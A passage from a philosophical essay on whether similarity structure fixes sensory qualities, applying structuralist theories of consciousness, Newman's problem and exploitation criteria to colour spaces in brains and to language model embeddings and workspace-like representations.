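Even Lyre holds that structure fixes only the specific content of an experience, and that some further mechanism, possibly a global workspace, has to make that content conscious. On his view, a system could have the right structure and no experiences.

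### Qualities that could change places

Suppose that four qualities lie at the corners of a square with sides of length 1, so that opposite corners are about 1.41 apart. A quarter turn moves every quality to a neighbour's place and keeps every distance the same. Each quality therefore has the same set of distances to the others, two of 1 and one of about 1.41. If a quality is nothing more than its place in this structure, nothing makes one corner red rather than green.

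An automorphism is a rearrangement of a domain's elements that preserves all the relations among them. According to Kleiner, structuralism about a domain is true if and only if the domain's only automorphism is the one that leaves every element where it is. Most of the mathematical spaces scientists use fail this condition. Ordinary flat space fails it, for example, because rotating the space moves points without changing the distances between them.

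Ekman's blue, green, yellow and red pass the test. Their six dissimilarities (72, 86, 91, 92, 96 and 99) are all different, so any rearrangement that preserves them must map each pair of colours to itself. Blue is the only colour in both the pair with dissimilarity 91 and the pair with dissimilarity 96, so it has to stay where it is. The same reasoning applies to the other three colours.

Passing in this way is too easy, because averages of ratings are seldom exactly equal. It makes more sense to measure how much a rearrangement changes the dissimilarities. Exchanging red and green replaces the dissimilarity of 72 between red and yellow with the 92 between green and yellow, a change of 20 points. But exchanging blue with green and yellow with red at the same time changes no dissimilarity by more than 6 points. If the ratings vary by that much from one group of people to another, these four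 colours are not enough to determine which arrangement is right, and we need the other ten.

Brouwer and Heeger's ring is in a weaker position. Eight evenly spaced colours form a regular octagon, which has 16 automorphisms. The loop in V4 shows that the colours are in the right order round a circle, but we know which point is red only because we know which stimulus produced it. (Gromov-Wasserstein alignment, a method of matching two structures by their distances alone, faces the same difficulty.)

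### The inverted spectrum

Symmetry is important to an old puzzle about colour. Perhaps ripe tomatoes look to one person the way grass looks to everyone else, and that person calls them "red" only because everyone learns the word from things like tomatoes. If nothing the person said or did could reveal the difference, no pattern of similarities seems to fix how red looks.

Kleiner points out that the puzzle assumes a symmetrical colour space. If exchanging red and green is not an automorphism, it changes some similarities, which will affect what the person says. On Ekman's numbers, someone with red and green exchanged would find a tomato less like a lemon in colour than other people do. Human colour space does seem to be asymmetrical, and one reason Kob gives is that yellows can be lighter than blues. Kleiner suggests that differences in how pleasant colours look might remove any remaining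 symmetries.

Clark could reply that an exchange that altered the similarities would show up in people's judgements, and that one that altered none of them would, by his definitions, not change any quality. But if the space were symmetrical, he would have to give the same definition to two colours that the perceiver can tell apart. Rosenthal's account does not need asymmetry, because it ties each quality to particular lights. On his account, two people who discriminate the same lights in the same way have the same qualities, whatever the shape of the space.

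A believer in intrinsic qualities will object that both replies are circular, and that seems right. The irregular shape of human colour space is stronger evidence, because it suggests that a simple exchange of red and green would be noticeable whichever theory is correct. But one possible creature with a symmetrical colour space is enough to raise the puzzle, since structuralism is a claim about what all qualities are, not just human ones.

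Asymmetry makes each place in a structure unique, but it does not prevent quite different things from having the same structure. For example, four stars could happen to lie at distances from one another that match the dissimilarities of Ekman's four colours.

### Newman's problem

Stars at those distances would be a coincidence, but the mathematician Max Newman showed in 1928 that objects can share a structure without one. He was replying to Bertrand Russell, who had argued in *The Analysis of Matter* that perception supports conclusions only about the structure of the physical world. For any four objects, such as a fork, a shoe, a candle and a stone, we can define a relation that holds to degree 91 between the fork and the shoe, to degree 96 between the fork and the candle, and so on through Ekman's table. Under that relation, the four objects have the structure of his four colours.

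In mathematics, a relation is any collection of ordered groups of objects, and the groups need not have anything in common. The relation among the fork, the shoe, the candle and the stone therefore exists as soon as the objects do. A collection needs only the right number of members for some relation to give it a certain structure. The long sentence about Ekman's colours is true if such a relation exists, so any 14 smells would satisfy it too.

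Kleiner (2024), in *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science*, argues that the problem affects any theory that assigns a structure to experience and is meant to cover non-human systems. An experimenter can show a person two patches and explain that the relation in question is how alike they look, but this explanation depends on a shared language. Kleiner thinks it is unavailable for non-human systems, including language models, because in his view they do not use language as people do. For these systems, a theory can specify the structure only in the abstract.

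Brouwer and Heeger's results illustrate both the problem and the way to avoid it. Once they had chosen one way of comparing patterns of activity, the claim that an area mirrors the hue circle could turn out false, and it was false of MT+. But because the colours produced distinguishable patterns in V1, anyone free to choose the comparison afterwards could define one that arranges those patterns in a perfect hue circle.

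Kleiner's solution is to tie each mathematical relation to an experienced one. Suppose someone's experience changes, so that some colours take the place of others. The experienced similarity must survive if the change preserves the mathematical relation, and disappear if it does not. An arbitrary relation would fail this test, because changes in experience can conflict with it. Kleiner acknowledges that the test cannot distinguish between structures with no symmetries, because no rearrangement preserves them. Structuralists need asymmetry to distinguish the qualities, so the solution helps least in the case that matters most to them.

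### Relations in space and time

Lyre answers Newman by restricting which relations count. He takes the idea from Russell, who wrote to Newman in April 1928 that he had not really meant that we know only the structure of the physical world. Russell said he had always assumed that perceptions have some relations in space and time to things outside them.

According to Lyre, the sense organs turn everything into nerve impulses, so they cannot pass on what light or pressure is in itself. They can still pass on some relations in space and time. Two taps at different points on the arm, one after the other, excite two separate nerve fibres in the same order. Light and taste have no such direct link with space and time, but the senses overlap. A person can see a black surface in the sun and feel that it is hot, or feel a sugar cube on the tongue and taste its sweetness. Lyre thinks these overlaps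 extend the link to the entire nervous system.

This mainly addresses how brain states can represent the world, and it helps less with the similarity of colours. Fink and colleagues say that two patterns are close when their activations are similar, even if the cells are far apart, so this closeness is not spatial. Lyre also describes neural maps, in which neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring features, and he treats V4 as such a map for colour. The relation could be spatial there, but brain cells stand in a vast number of spatial relations, and he would still have to say which of them matter.

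Something to fill this role is harder to find in a language model. The physical distances between its memory cells are a poor candidate, because an engineer could move the row for "orange" to another part of the chip and update its address without changing any output. The order of the tokens in a text is a better candidate, since a model's activations depend on it. But that order would anchor only the relations of before and after within a text, and a model that receives only text has no second sense to overlap with the first.

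Cosine similarity is the obvious substitute. If an investigator chooses it in advance, a match between the model's similarities and human judgements would be informative, because the two could have failed to match. But the measure is still the investigator's choice, and straight-line distance can give a different answer, as in the example of the lengthened arrow for orange.

A match is not evidence of shared structure if the investigator can choose any linear transformation after seeing the data. Such a transformation only weights and adds the numbers in each embedding, but if none of 14 GPT-2 embeddings is a weighted sum of the others, one can be found that maps them to any 14 points on a plane. An investigator could therefore arrange the tokens for 14 kitchen utensils in Ekman's colour circle. In *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context*, Paßler and Doerig (2024)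 argue that the surrounding computation determines what the dimensions are, so their view places a requirement on how a system uses a structure as well as on the structure itself.

### Conditions on a system

Clark and Lyre write about sensory systems, but the claim that a quality is its place in a structure doesn't by itself require one. A system could satisfy its conditions without receiving light or sound. The system would need a whole family of inner states, because under holism it isn't enough to match a few selected items. Several inner states could share one place, as long as the relations among the places matched the relations among the qualities.

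The view assumes that each family of qualities has a boundary, as when Fink and colleagues speak of a domain such as the colours within vision. In a language model, the embedding of "red" has a cosine similarity with the embedding of every other token, including "Tuesday". A strict holist has to say whether those relations also help make the state what it is. If they do, a match confined to colour words would not be enough.

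The structure must also have no symmetries, or at least none that remain after accounting for measurement uncertainty. The photographer's light meter, which appeared to meet Rosenthal's conditions, fails this requirement if its scale is evenly spaced, because reversing the scale swaps bright and dark without changing any distance. A meter with an uneven scale would pass, but so would many other things. Fink and colleagues accept that investigators who capture only a very simple structure, as they may for hunger and fullness, might find a match in any part of the brain.

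Finally, the investigator has to specify the relation among the inner states on grounds other than the match it produces, and needs independent evidence about the qualities being matched. *How-tests for consciousness and direct neurophenomenal structuralism* makes the second requirement explicit, stating that researchers cannot study the structure of experience without some first-person access, however indirect. People's similarity judgements provide that evidence for human colour. If a language model's reports cannot provide it, researchers can compare the model's inner states only with the quality structures of humans or other animals, and would not recognise a family of qualities unlike any of these.

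## The view that similarity structure counts only if the system uses it

An investigator can choose a relation among inner states by asking which relations the system uses, without looking at the match the chosen relation produces. Philosophers call such use exploitation. A system exploits a structural correspondence if the correspondence helps explain why the system succeeds at some task.

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) gives a famous example from rats. The hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, contains place cells, each of which is most active when the rat is in a particular spot. Cells for adjacent spots excite one another strongly, so the pattern of excitation corresponds to the layout of the surroundings. Several models of route planning propose that the network can run while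 the rat stays still and use these connections to find the shortest way to a goal. If these models are right, the rat reaches its food partly because the correspondence is accurate.

By contrast, an ant whose trail in the sand happened to look like Winston Churchill would not have drawn him. Paßler and Doerig borrow this example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam to show that a correspondence means little when nothing depends on it. The same reasoning makes Newman's problem much less serious, since nothing uses the relation among the fork, the shoe, the candle and the stone.

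### Four criteria for structures in the brain

Paßler and Doerig ask which structures in the brain could underlie the content of an experience. They point out that all evidence about the structure of experience comes from behaviour, mainly similarity judgements. People's judgements can reveal a neural structure that mirrors experience only if the structure shapes those judgements and they preserve its relations. From this they derive four criteria, which they call sensitivity, organization, exploitation and contextualization.

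A structure that failed the criteria might still underlie experience, but no similarity experiment would detect it. Paßler and Doerig therefore claim only that structuralism needs the criteria in order to be "empirically relevant".

Sensitivity requires that changes in the structure affect later processing. Painting the neurons different colours would not affect anything the brain does, so a pattern in the paint would not count. The position of neurons does not count either. Neighbouring cells in the visual cortex respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field, as in a map, but a cell that moved and kept all its connections would respond as before, and so would every cell that receives its signals. If experience mirrored position, moving the cell would change the experience in a way that the person could not report. This counts against a spatial reading of Lyre's neural maps, since the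 relevant relation has to lie in what the cells do.

Organization requires the difference to be systematic, so that similar states carry similar contents. Paul Revere's allies used one lantern to signal that the British were coming by land and two to signal that they were coming by sea. This code was arbitrary and would have worked just as well the other way round. If a lantern's brightness had signalled the size of the army, similar signals would have meant armies of similar size. Honeybees have a signal of this kind, a dance in which the number of wiggles indicates how far away nectar is. A slight error in the dance changes the distance signalled only slightly, whereas a slight error in a word can change its meaning much more, as when "tomato" turns into "tornado".

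The bees' dance meets this criterion but fails the next one, exploitation, which requires later processes to use the relations among the signals. Two dances differ in proportion to the distances they indicate, but bees respond to each dance by itself and do not compare dances to work out how far apart two patches of flowers are.

Paßler and Doerig's example from the brain is a "winner-takes-all" read-out, which passes on only the strongest signal. In an invented illustration, four cells respond to red light with activity of (1, 0.6, 0.2, 0), to orange with (0.6, 1, 0.6, 0) and to blue with (0, 0, 0, 1). Red and orange are 0.69 apart, and orange and blue are 1.65 apart. If the next stage keeps only the most active cell, red becomes (1, 0, 0, 0), orange (0, 1, 0, 0) and blue (0, 0, 0, 1), and every pair is 1.41 apart. Researchers who recorded from the four cells would find a colour space in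 which orange is closer to red than to blue, but the rest of the brain would receive only a label for each colour, with no information about how similar the colours are.

Qasim Zaidi and Bevil Conway have proposed a read-out of this kind for colour. Their proposal is a problem for Fink and colleagues, whose case for V4 rests on how well its activity matches the hue circle. But people judge orange to be more like red than like blue, and if V4 passed on only labels, those judgements would have to draw on similarities in some other area. So the objection could rule out V4, but the brain would still have a colour space elsewhere.

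Contextualization concerns what the dimensions of a space stand for. The meaning of a firefly's flash depends on who receives it, since it signals a mate to another firefly and a meal to a predator. Paßler and Doerig make the same point about two spaces in the brain. Colours vary from red to green and from blue to yellow, while feelings vary from unpleasant to pleasant and from calm to excited. Both sets could occupy spaces with the same geometry, just as a language model might arrange the days of the week in a ring like that of the hues. Nothing within either space would then determine whether it represents colours or feelings. If someone exchanged the two groups of neurons and connected each to the other's inputs and outputs, the former colour cells would process feelings.

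This criterion changes structuralism more than the others do. Clark and Lyre hold that a quality is its place among the other qualities, whereas Paßler and Doerig allow that the same place could belong to either a colour or a feeling. A structuralist could reply that the connections to the rest of the brain are also structure, but the relevant structure would then be much larger than a colour space. Or the structuralist could accept that content depends partly on what causes the activity, which is close to how Rosenthal ties each quality to particular lights. Either way, a match between a language model's colour words and the human colour space would cover too little to settle the matter.

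### What a language model's structure could represent

Williams applies the idea of exploitation to language models and divides it into two requirements. The model's later processing must be causally sensitive to the internal relation, and the model's success must depend on how well that relation corresponds to something else.

He cites an experiment by Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick as evidence of causal sensitivity. They gave language models a question and answer about the capital of France, followed by a question about the capital of Poland. At certain layers, the models added a list of numbers to the current activation, which changed their provisional answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same list while the models were processing other countries, it tended to change "China" to "Beijing" and "Somalia" to "Mogadishu".

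The intervention often raised the right city in the model's ranking without making it the answer, and in 37 per cent of cases it had no effect. Williams speculates that the model may calculate the step from France to Paris and then take the same step from Poland. For example, if France were at (2, 1) and Paris at (3, 5), the step would be (1, 4). Taking that step from Poland at (6, 2) would lead to Warsaw at (7, 6).

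A model that worked in this way would use one relation between its activations, but it might not use others, such as the distances between them or their cosine similarities. Williams thinks researchers have to establish the model's sensitivity to each relation separately. A table of cosine similarities may therefore include many that the model doesn't use.

Williams illustrates the other requirement with a frog. The distances between patterns of activity in its brain might, by chance, match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain used the distances between its activity patterns, the asteroids would have nothing to do with its success in catching flies. In a language model, word use could explain a match with colour space. How people use "turquoise" and "navy" partly reflects how the colours look, so a model that tracked only the use of the words would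 end up with a structure resembling colour space as a by-product.

### What a text-only model is trying to get right

In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the general worry with a story. Two people on separate desert islands exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually starts answering in place of one of the people. Its replies may seem sensible, but it has no way of connecting the signals for "coconut" with coconuts.

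Williams thinks that the story is most persuasive if only causal or informational contact with things can give a state its content. A structural account seems to avoid this assumption, since a structure can correspond to things the system has never had contact with. But the problem returns when the account appeals to success. A text-only model receives and produces text. If its tasks concern only text, a correspondence with coconuts or colours seems to contribute nothing to its success. His argument does not cover models that take in images or control robots, because their tasks can involve things other than text more directly.

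Whether a text-only model's tasks concern only text depends on how we describe them. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would fail if its task were to name the capital, but succeed if its task were to predict what people write.

Following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, Williams chooses between such descriptions by looking at history. Frogs snap at small black flying things, but the habit lasted because those things were food, so a frog that catches an inedible speck has failed. For a language model, the corresponding history is its training. In the first stage, pre-training, the algorithm corrects the model whenever it gives too little probability to the token that came next. The algorithm does not penalize a likely continuation for being false, so the task is to predict text.

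Many chatbots then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, another network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide further training. The raters may be told to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers. Williams concludes that such a model can have the task of saying things that are true or otherwise appropriate, because what an answer means now helps determine whether the model continues to give it.

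The conclusion needs some care because raters can reward only what seems true to them, so a convincing falsehood may score as well as a fact. The difference between seeming true and being true matters less for colours, because the raters who assess an answer about whether teal resembles green have colour vision, and judgements like theirs are the evidence for the human colour space. Developers also train models on tasks with checkable results, such as writing code that has to pass tests. By Williams's reasoning, getting those results right would also be part of the task.

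Even a model that has only been pre-trained might represent the world in order to predict text. To continue a passage by someone who is bad at geography, it could start from the real capitals and then introduce plausible mistakes. It could also go straight from the words for countries to the words that usually accompany them. We can't tell which method the model uses just from knowing its task.

### A test by intervention

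Williams proposes to test this by adjusting the model's activations at one layer so that they correspond more closely either to the real relations between countries and capitals or to the statistics of the words. If the model uses the real relations, then at some layer the first change should improve its performance more than the second. The test requires cases where the two structures differ. For example, "Australia" may well occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra".

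Yida Chen and colleagues ran a similar experiment on places. They trained probes, small programs that estimate a property from a model's activations, to predict the latitude and longitude of a city mentioned in the text. They then changed the activations so that the predictions moved closer to the correct coordinates or further away. Moving them further away made the models much worse at completing a sentence about which country the city is in, and moving them closer helped slightly.

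Williams has two reservations. The researchers judged success by whether the models' answers were true, but he thinks they should have used the probability of the answers in human text, because the models had no training from human feedback. They also did not try changing the correspondence with word statistics, which might have had a larger effect.

Colour words would suit the full test. "Black" and "white" often occur together but are at opposite ends of the lightness scale. An experimenter could move a model's activations for the two words closer together, to match how the words are used, or further apart, to match how the colours look, and see which change improved the model's answers about colour.

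Williams concludes that having only text doesn't in principle prevent a model from representing the world, but that the evidence so far is only suggestive. His question is also narrower than the question about sensory qualities. A model that uses the positions of cities doesn't thereby sense Tokyo, and a model that uses the similarities of colours may likewise not sense red.

### How theories of consciousness read out a quality space

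On Rosenthal's theory, some further process has to make a sensory quality conscious. In *Quality space computations for consciousness* (2024), Fleming and Shea asked how that process involves the structure of the space, and compared three families of theory. Localist theories place the basis of a conscious experience in the sensory areas. Workspace theories require sensory information to be broadcast or shared, and higher-order theories require a further state that represents or monitors the sensory state.

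The answer depends on how much of the structure people experience. On what Fleming and Shea call the instantiated-relations view, people experience only the relations between qualities that are present, such as the red and the green of a ripe and an unripe tomato side by side. Similarly, the mercury in a thermometer stands at one of many possible levels, but the reading does not represent the other levels.

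On the whole-structure view, the entire quality space affects what each experience is like. Fleming and Shea compare this to the blue dot on a phone's map, which represents where the user is in relation to everything else on the screen. If the map covered a larger area, the same dot would represent more. The view fits well with structuralism, especially the holism of Fink and colleagues.

Fleming and Shea also distinguish full-content theories from lean ones. On a full-content theory, the further process must represent the content again. In Rosenthal's version, a thought represents a sensory quality by its location in the quality space. In Dehaene's version of the workspace theory, the broadcast encodes the full content, like a barcode. On a lean theory, the further process only lets the existing content through. In Hakwan Lau's theory of perceptual reality monitoring, which falls in between,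 a mechanism keeps an index of sensory states and classifies some of them as reflecting the outside world rather than noise or imagination. In his view, the similarities between the index entries determine what the experiences are like.

| Theory | What makes a sensory state conscious | Can the whole structure shape each experience? |
|---|---|---|
| Localist | Activity within the sensory areas | Yes |
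| Higher-order thought (Rosenthal) | A thought that represents the state's place in the quality space | Only if the thought represents the whole structure |
| Workspace with a full copy (Dehaene) | A broadcast that encodes the content again | Only if the broadcast encodes the whole structure |
| Perceptual reality monitoring (Lau) | An index entry that classifies the state as reflecting reality | Only if the index reproduces the whole structure |
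| Higher-order state space (lean) | A tag that marks the state as reliable enough | Yes |
| Global playground (lean workspace) | Sharing among many areas without a copy | Yes |

Every theory in the table is compatible with the instantiated-relations view. Evidence for the whole-structure view would favour the localist and lean theories, because under the others a system would have to reproduce an entire quality space to make one shade conscious.

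Brain recordings give some support to the same side. While someone looks at a picture, activity in the visual areas declines, but the pattern of similarities among responses to different pictures stays the same. Activity in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is more short-lived. The dimensions of its code also stretch or shrink depending on what matters for the task, which suggests that the code has less to do with how things look. Fleming and Shea point out, however, that similarity judgements can also change with the task, so the experience may be changing too. A separate difficulty for lean higher-order theories is that they would not predict the detailed sensory content that researchers have found in prefrontal activity.

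Paßler and Doerig object to part of this comparison. They argue that a pattern in a sensory area does not determine whether its dimensions stand for colours or feelings, so neither a localist theory nor a theory that copies the pattern into a workspace explains the content. Lean theories seem to have the same problem, because they take their contents from the sensory areas. They could avoid it if the process that shares a pattern also preserved the pattern's connections to the processes that use it.

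Where researchers would need to look in a language model depends on which theory is correct. If a full-content theory is correct, a colour space in the embeddings could affect experience only if some later representation reproduced it. A lean theory would require only a suitable process that gave those embeddings, or the activations that develop from them, access to the rest of the system.

Fleming and Shea also leave open whether quality spaces are confined to the senses. People can order faces, emotions and the meanings of thoughts by similarity. If these orderings are quality spaces too, having one does not show that a state is sensory.

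### Neurons that stay silent

The whole-structure view has the surprising consequence that disabling inactive neurons can change how a color looks. Suppose that someone sees red while the cells that would respond to green are silent, and that an experimenter disables those cells without altering the activity for red. The whole-structure view predicts that red will look different, while the instantiated-relations view predicts that it will look the same.

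Fleming and Shea compare the space to a sheet on which one point stands for red. If someone cuts a piece out of a stretched rubber sheet, the rest changes shape and the point moves, but if the sheet is paper, the point stays where it was. Only the paper case can distinguish the two views, because in the rubber case the damage has altered the activity for red, and any theory would predict a change in experience. To test the paper case, an experimenter would have to alter the space and then restore the original pattern for red exactly, perhaps by using light to control individual neurons.

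Nobody has done this. The closest result Fleming and Shea report is by Chen Song and colleagues, who used a training procedure meant to strengthen the connections between two points in the visual field. Afterwards, the perceived distance between untrained points had also changed. Fleming and Shea find this intriguing evidence for the whole-structure view, but the training may also have altered the activity for the untrained points, which could itself explain the change in perceived distance.

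Integrated information theory goes further than the whole-structure view. It holds that the structure of an experience mirrors everything that the parts of a system, including inactive ones, could cause in one another. Paßler and Doerig object that silencing an inactive neuron, or removing an inactive connection, changes this structure without changing any current processing, and conclude that the change cannot affect the similarities people report. But a neuron that is inactive for red may be active for green, so losing it could well affect a later judgement of how alike the two colours are. Their argument is therefore sound only for what the person can report at that moment.

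The same point makes the paper case very hard to test. The areas that produce a report about red would receive the same signals as before, so they should produce the same report even if red now looked different. Fleming and Shea suggest disabling cells in animals and testing how similar the animals find various stimuli. But such tests compare several states, and disabling the cells would change some of those states on either view, so it is hard to see which behaviour could decide between the two views.

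*Beyond Accommodation*, a commentary on Fleming and Shea's article, welcomes their interest in structure but argues that integrated information theory had already predicted many of their insights. It also questions whether silent neurons and local sideways connections can matter on a functionalist theory, which defines mental states by what they do. A functionalist can answer that what a state does includes what it would do in other circumstances, which changes when the cells for green are disabled.

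The complaint about credit is more convincing, because a result supports a theory more if the theory predicted it than if the theory can merely accommodate it. But integrated information theory gains this extra support only once someone shows that silent neurons affect experience.

### Sparse and smooth coding

In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Butlin, Long and colleagues drew up a well-known list of 14 indicators of consciousness, based on scientific theories. They think a system with more of these indicators is more likely to be conscious, but they don't treat any one as decisive. Indicator HOT-4 is "sparse and smooth coding generating a 'quality space'". It is one of the indicators drawn from computational higher-order theories, such as perceptual reality monitoring.

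In neuroscience, a code is usually called sparse if each stimulus activates only a small share of the cells. It is smooth if a small change in the stimulus produces only a small change in the activity. Suppose there are 36 hues in a circle, each with its own cell. Each hue activates its own cell and the two cells beside it, so only three of the 36 are active at a time. Neighboring hues share two active cells, hues two steps apart share one, and all other pairs share none.

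This is enough to order the hues, because the investigator can go round the circle from neighbour to neighbour, as with just noticeable differences. The overlaps are informative because the code is smooth. If each hue activated three cells at random, the code would still be sparse, but the number of cells two hues shared would not depend on how alike they are.

Butlin and colleagues think that standard machine-learning methods could provide most of the indicators one at a time, though combining them would take experiments. Deep networks, which include language models, are nearly smooth without special effort. Their layers perform continuous calculations, so a slight change in a layer's input normally produces a slight change in its output. Their activations are not usually sparse, because most of the numbers in them differ from zero, but engineers can train networks to keep more of them at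 zero. In a language model, the smoothness applies only to the numbers, since the tokens it receives do not change by degrees.

HOT-4 also concerns only the code, and a code can generate a quality space that the system doesn't use. The other higher-order indicators include a mechanism that distinguishes reliable perceptual representations from noise, and a general system for forming beliefs and choosing actions that takes account of the mechanism's output. A system that satisfied only HOT-4 would at best meet the organization criterion.

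### The format of the contents in Claude's workspace

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported that some of Claude's representations form something like a global workspace. They searched Claude's activations for directions that, on average, make the model more likely to produce a particular token later, and they call the set of these directions the J-space. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) assess the workspace claim and comment on the format of the workspace's contents.

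Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache note that activity in the J-space is "spiky", with more extreme values than a bell curve would produce. They would expect this from a continuous system that imitates discrete symbols, and they believe high-level conscious human thought has a similar format. When the evidence in a text is ambiguous, early layers represent the ambiguity, but the J-space in later layers quickly settles on one interpretation.

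This looks rather like a winner-takes-all read-out, which would be evidence against a quality space there. It isn't conclusive, because a content can enter the workspace all at once and still have graded similarities to the others. The direction for "orange" might be closer to the direction for "red" than to the one for "blue", and later layers might use that difference.

Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long suggest in the same collection that the contents of the J-space are naturally understood as "cognitive and conceptualised". If there is anything it is like for Claude to have such a content in its workspace, it would resemble a person's thinking about the corresponding concept. They contrast this with bodily pleasures, pains and emotions, which seem to differ in kind from thinking in words. They also mention that consciousness might require a special format of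 representation, which the contents of the J-space might lack. On Carruthers's requirement, contents of this sort could not become conscious on their own.

But the method favours such contents because it defines the J-space by the model's list of tokens. Butlin and his co-authors point out that "dog", "DOG" and the French "chien" may each have a direction, while a concept such as sheepdog may have no single token. The model's real workspace, if it has one, may contain concepts that the J-space misses. It could also contain representations with a finer structure than words, such as a graded representation of shades between red and orange, and a search for tokens would be a poor way to find them.

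## Whether token embeddings meet the conditions

The embedding table is the easiest place to look for a quality space in a language model, because an investigator can compare any two rows without running the model. A row is also the first internal state that a token produces, so it is the closest counterpart to the state that light produces in an eye.

### No token is a near miss

To find just noticeable differences (JNDs), an experimenter has to make stimuli gradually more alike, for example by shifting an orange light towards red. The experimenter can't gradually shift the token "orange" towards the token "red", because the model's vocabulary has no tokens between them. Token ID numbers are only labels, so token 1,000 need not be more like token 1,001 than like token 40,000.

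Rosenthal wrote his account for perceivers, so applying it to tokens is an extrapolation, but tokens seem clearly to fail its conditions. He individuates a quality by the barely discriminable neighbours of its stimulus, and a token has no such neighbours. He also assigns two qualities to the same sense only if a chain of just-noticeable differences connects them. No such chain connects any two tokens, so each token would be a separate sense with a single quality.

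The method also requires a limit to what the system can discriminate, but the embedding lookup has no such limit because every token has its own row. Later layers do not seem to merge the tokens either. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), Nikolaou and colleagues proved that language models of the usual design almost surely give different texts different activations. The proof treats the model's parameters as real numbers, whereas computers round them, so it applies only approximately to an actual model. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the texts with the closest final activations were nearly identical pieces of computer code. Most differed only in the blank lines at the end, yet their activations were still clearly apart.

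Different activations can still lead to almost the same behaviour. Suppose a model answers a question with "yes" 60 per cent of the time after one text and 60.1 per cent of the time after another. Anyone who reads the model's internal probabilities can see the difference, but an experimenter who sees only the answers, as with a human participant, would need millions of them to detect it. There could therefore be a limit to how finely a model's responses distinguish texts, even if its inner states have no such limit. That would meet one of Rosenthal's conditions, but graded stimuli would still be lacking.

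### Blending two embeddings

Young and colleagues faced the same difficulty with molecules and dealt with it by mixing them. Embeddings can be mixed too. In the invented example from the opening section, red was (4, 3) and orange was (3, 4). The point halfway between them is (3.5, 3.5), and an experimenter could move from red to orange in steps of any size.

In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) put blends of the embeddings for "apples" and "bananas" into a prompt where a word would normally go and asked Llama 3 whether the things named were red. As the blend moved from apples to bananas, the answer changed smoothly from "yes" to "no". The model accepted every blend as a fruit. Asked for the fruit's most common colour, Llama 3 and several other models answered "green" in the middle of the range, although the blends there did not match any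 known token.

They also varied a token's "duration", their term for the weight it carries when the model combines information from different tokens. One prompt contained the word "apple" four times and asked how many fruits it mentioned. As the researchers reduced the duration of those four tokens, Llama 3's answer fell from 4 to 3, then to 2 and 1.

These results show that the later layers respond in a graded way. An experimenter could presumably measure just-noticeable differences by putting two blends into one prompt, asking the model whether they are the same, and making them more similar until its answers no longer distinguish them. In the questions that Marro and colleagues report, the model classified blends rather than comparing neighbouring ones.

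Such thresholds might not satisfy Rosenthal even if someone found them. Anyone can sniff a mixture of two odours, but no text produces a blend of two token embeddings, so the experimenter has to write the numbers directly into the model. This objection is not decisive, because people with cochlear implants hear even though the implant bypasses the ear's own receptors and stimulates the auditory nerve directly. But the implant passes on sounds from outside, and nothing outside the model corresponds to a point halfway between the embeddings of "apple" and "banana".

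Blending also changes what counts as the stimulus, which is a more serious problem. In the blending experiment, the embedding plays the role that light plays in Rosenthal's account, so any qualities the thresholds revealed would belong to later activations. The experiment could not show that the embedding table is a quality space, because it uses distances within the table as its physical scale.

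An experimenter could also vary the text in small steps instead of the token, for example by writing the wavelengths of two lights as numerals, starting with 580 and 581 nanometres, and adding decimal places to make the difference as small as desired. But a model can report that two numerals differ by comparing their digits, without representing any similarity between the colours. This too would test activations, since a digit's embedding is the same in every number.

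### Tokens that a model might confuse

Some tokens in a model's vocabulary hardly ever occur in its training text, so training rarely adjusts their embeddings. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) is about detecting these under-trained tokens automatically. Its title alludes to "SolidGoldMagikarp", a token that Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins wrote about in 2023. A model may well respond to two under-trained tokens in the same way, and someone defending a quality space could cite this as evidence that there is a limit to what the model can discriminate after all.

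A limit of that kind would not produce a JND, because the confused tokens are indistinguishable from the start and no third token can be moved gradually towards them. The confusion would also provide little evidence about content, since a model could confuse a username with a scrap of computer code simply because it had little or no training on either. Common words such as "red" would be unaffected.

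Confusions can indicate similarity when they are frequent and graded. Clark suggested that the probability of confusing two stimuli might help to order the qualities of animals that cannot describe what they perceive. Rosenthal doubts that tables of such probabilities would yield similarity relations robust enough for multidimensional scaling. The method looks even less promising for tokens. If a model never mistakes "red" for either "orange" or "Tuesday", both confusion probabilities are zero and don't show which word is more similar to "red". So neither blending nor confusion identifies neighbours within the embedding table, as Rosenthal's theory requires.

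### How text makes two embeddings similar

Clark's and Lyre's versions of the theory do not depend on JNDs, and the embedding table has a similarity structure. But it is not obvious what the similarities are similarities of. The written word "hot" looks more like "hat" than like "cold", and hot and cold are at opposite ends of the temperature scale. But the embeddings for "hot" and "cold" tend to be close, because people use them in the same sorts of sentence, about weather, water and food.

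Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain how text produces such an arrangement. They prove their results for word embedding models such as word2vec, which are much simpler than language models and learn only from how often words occur near one another. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i, and let Pᵢⱼ be the probability of finding words i and j close together. In their experiments "close together" meant within 16 words, with nearer pairs counting for more. If writers scattered words at random, Pᵢⱼ would equal Pᵢ × Pⱼ. Training adjusts the embeddings until their dot products approximate

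Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

M is zero if two words occur together as often as chance predicts, positive if they do so more often, and negative if less often. If they occur together four times as often as chance predicts, M is (4 − 1) / 2.5 = 1.2.

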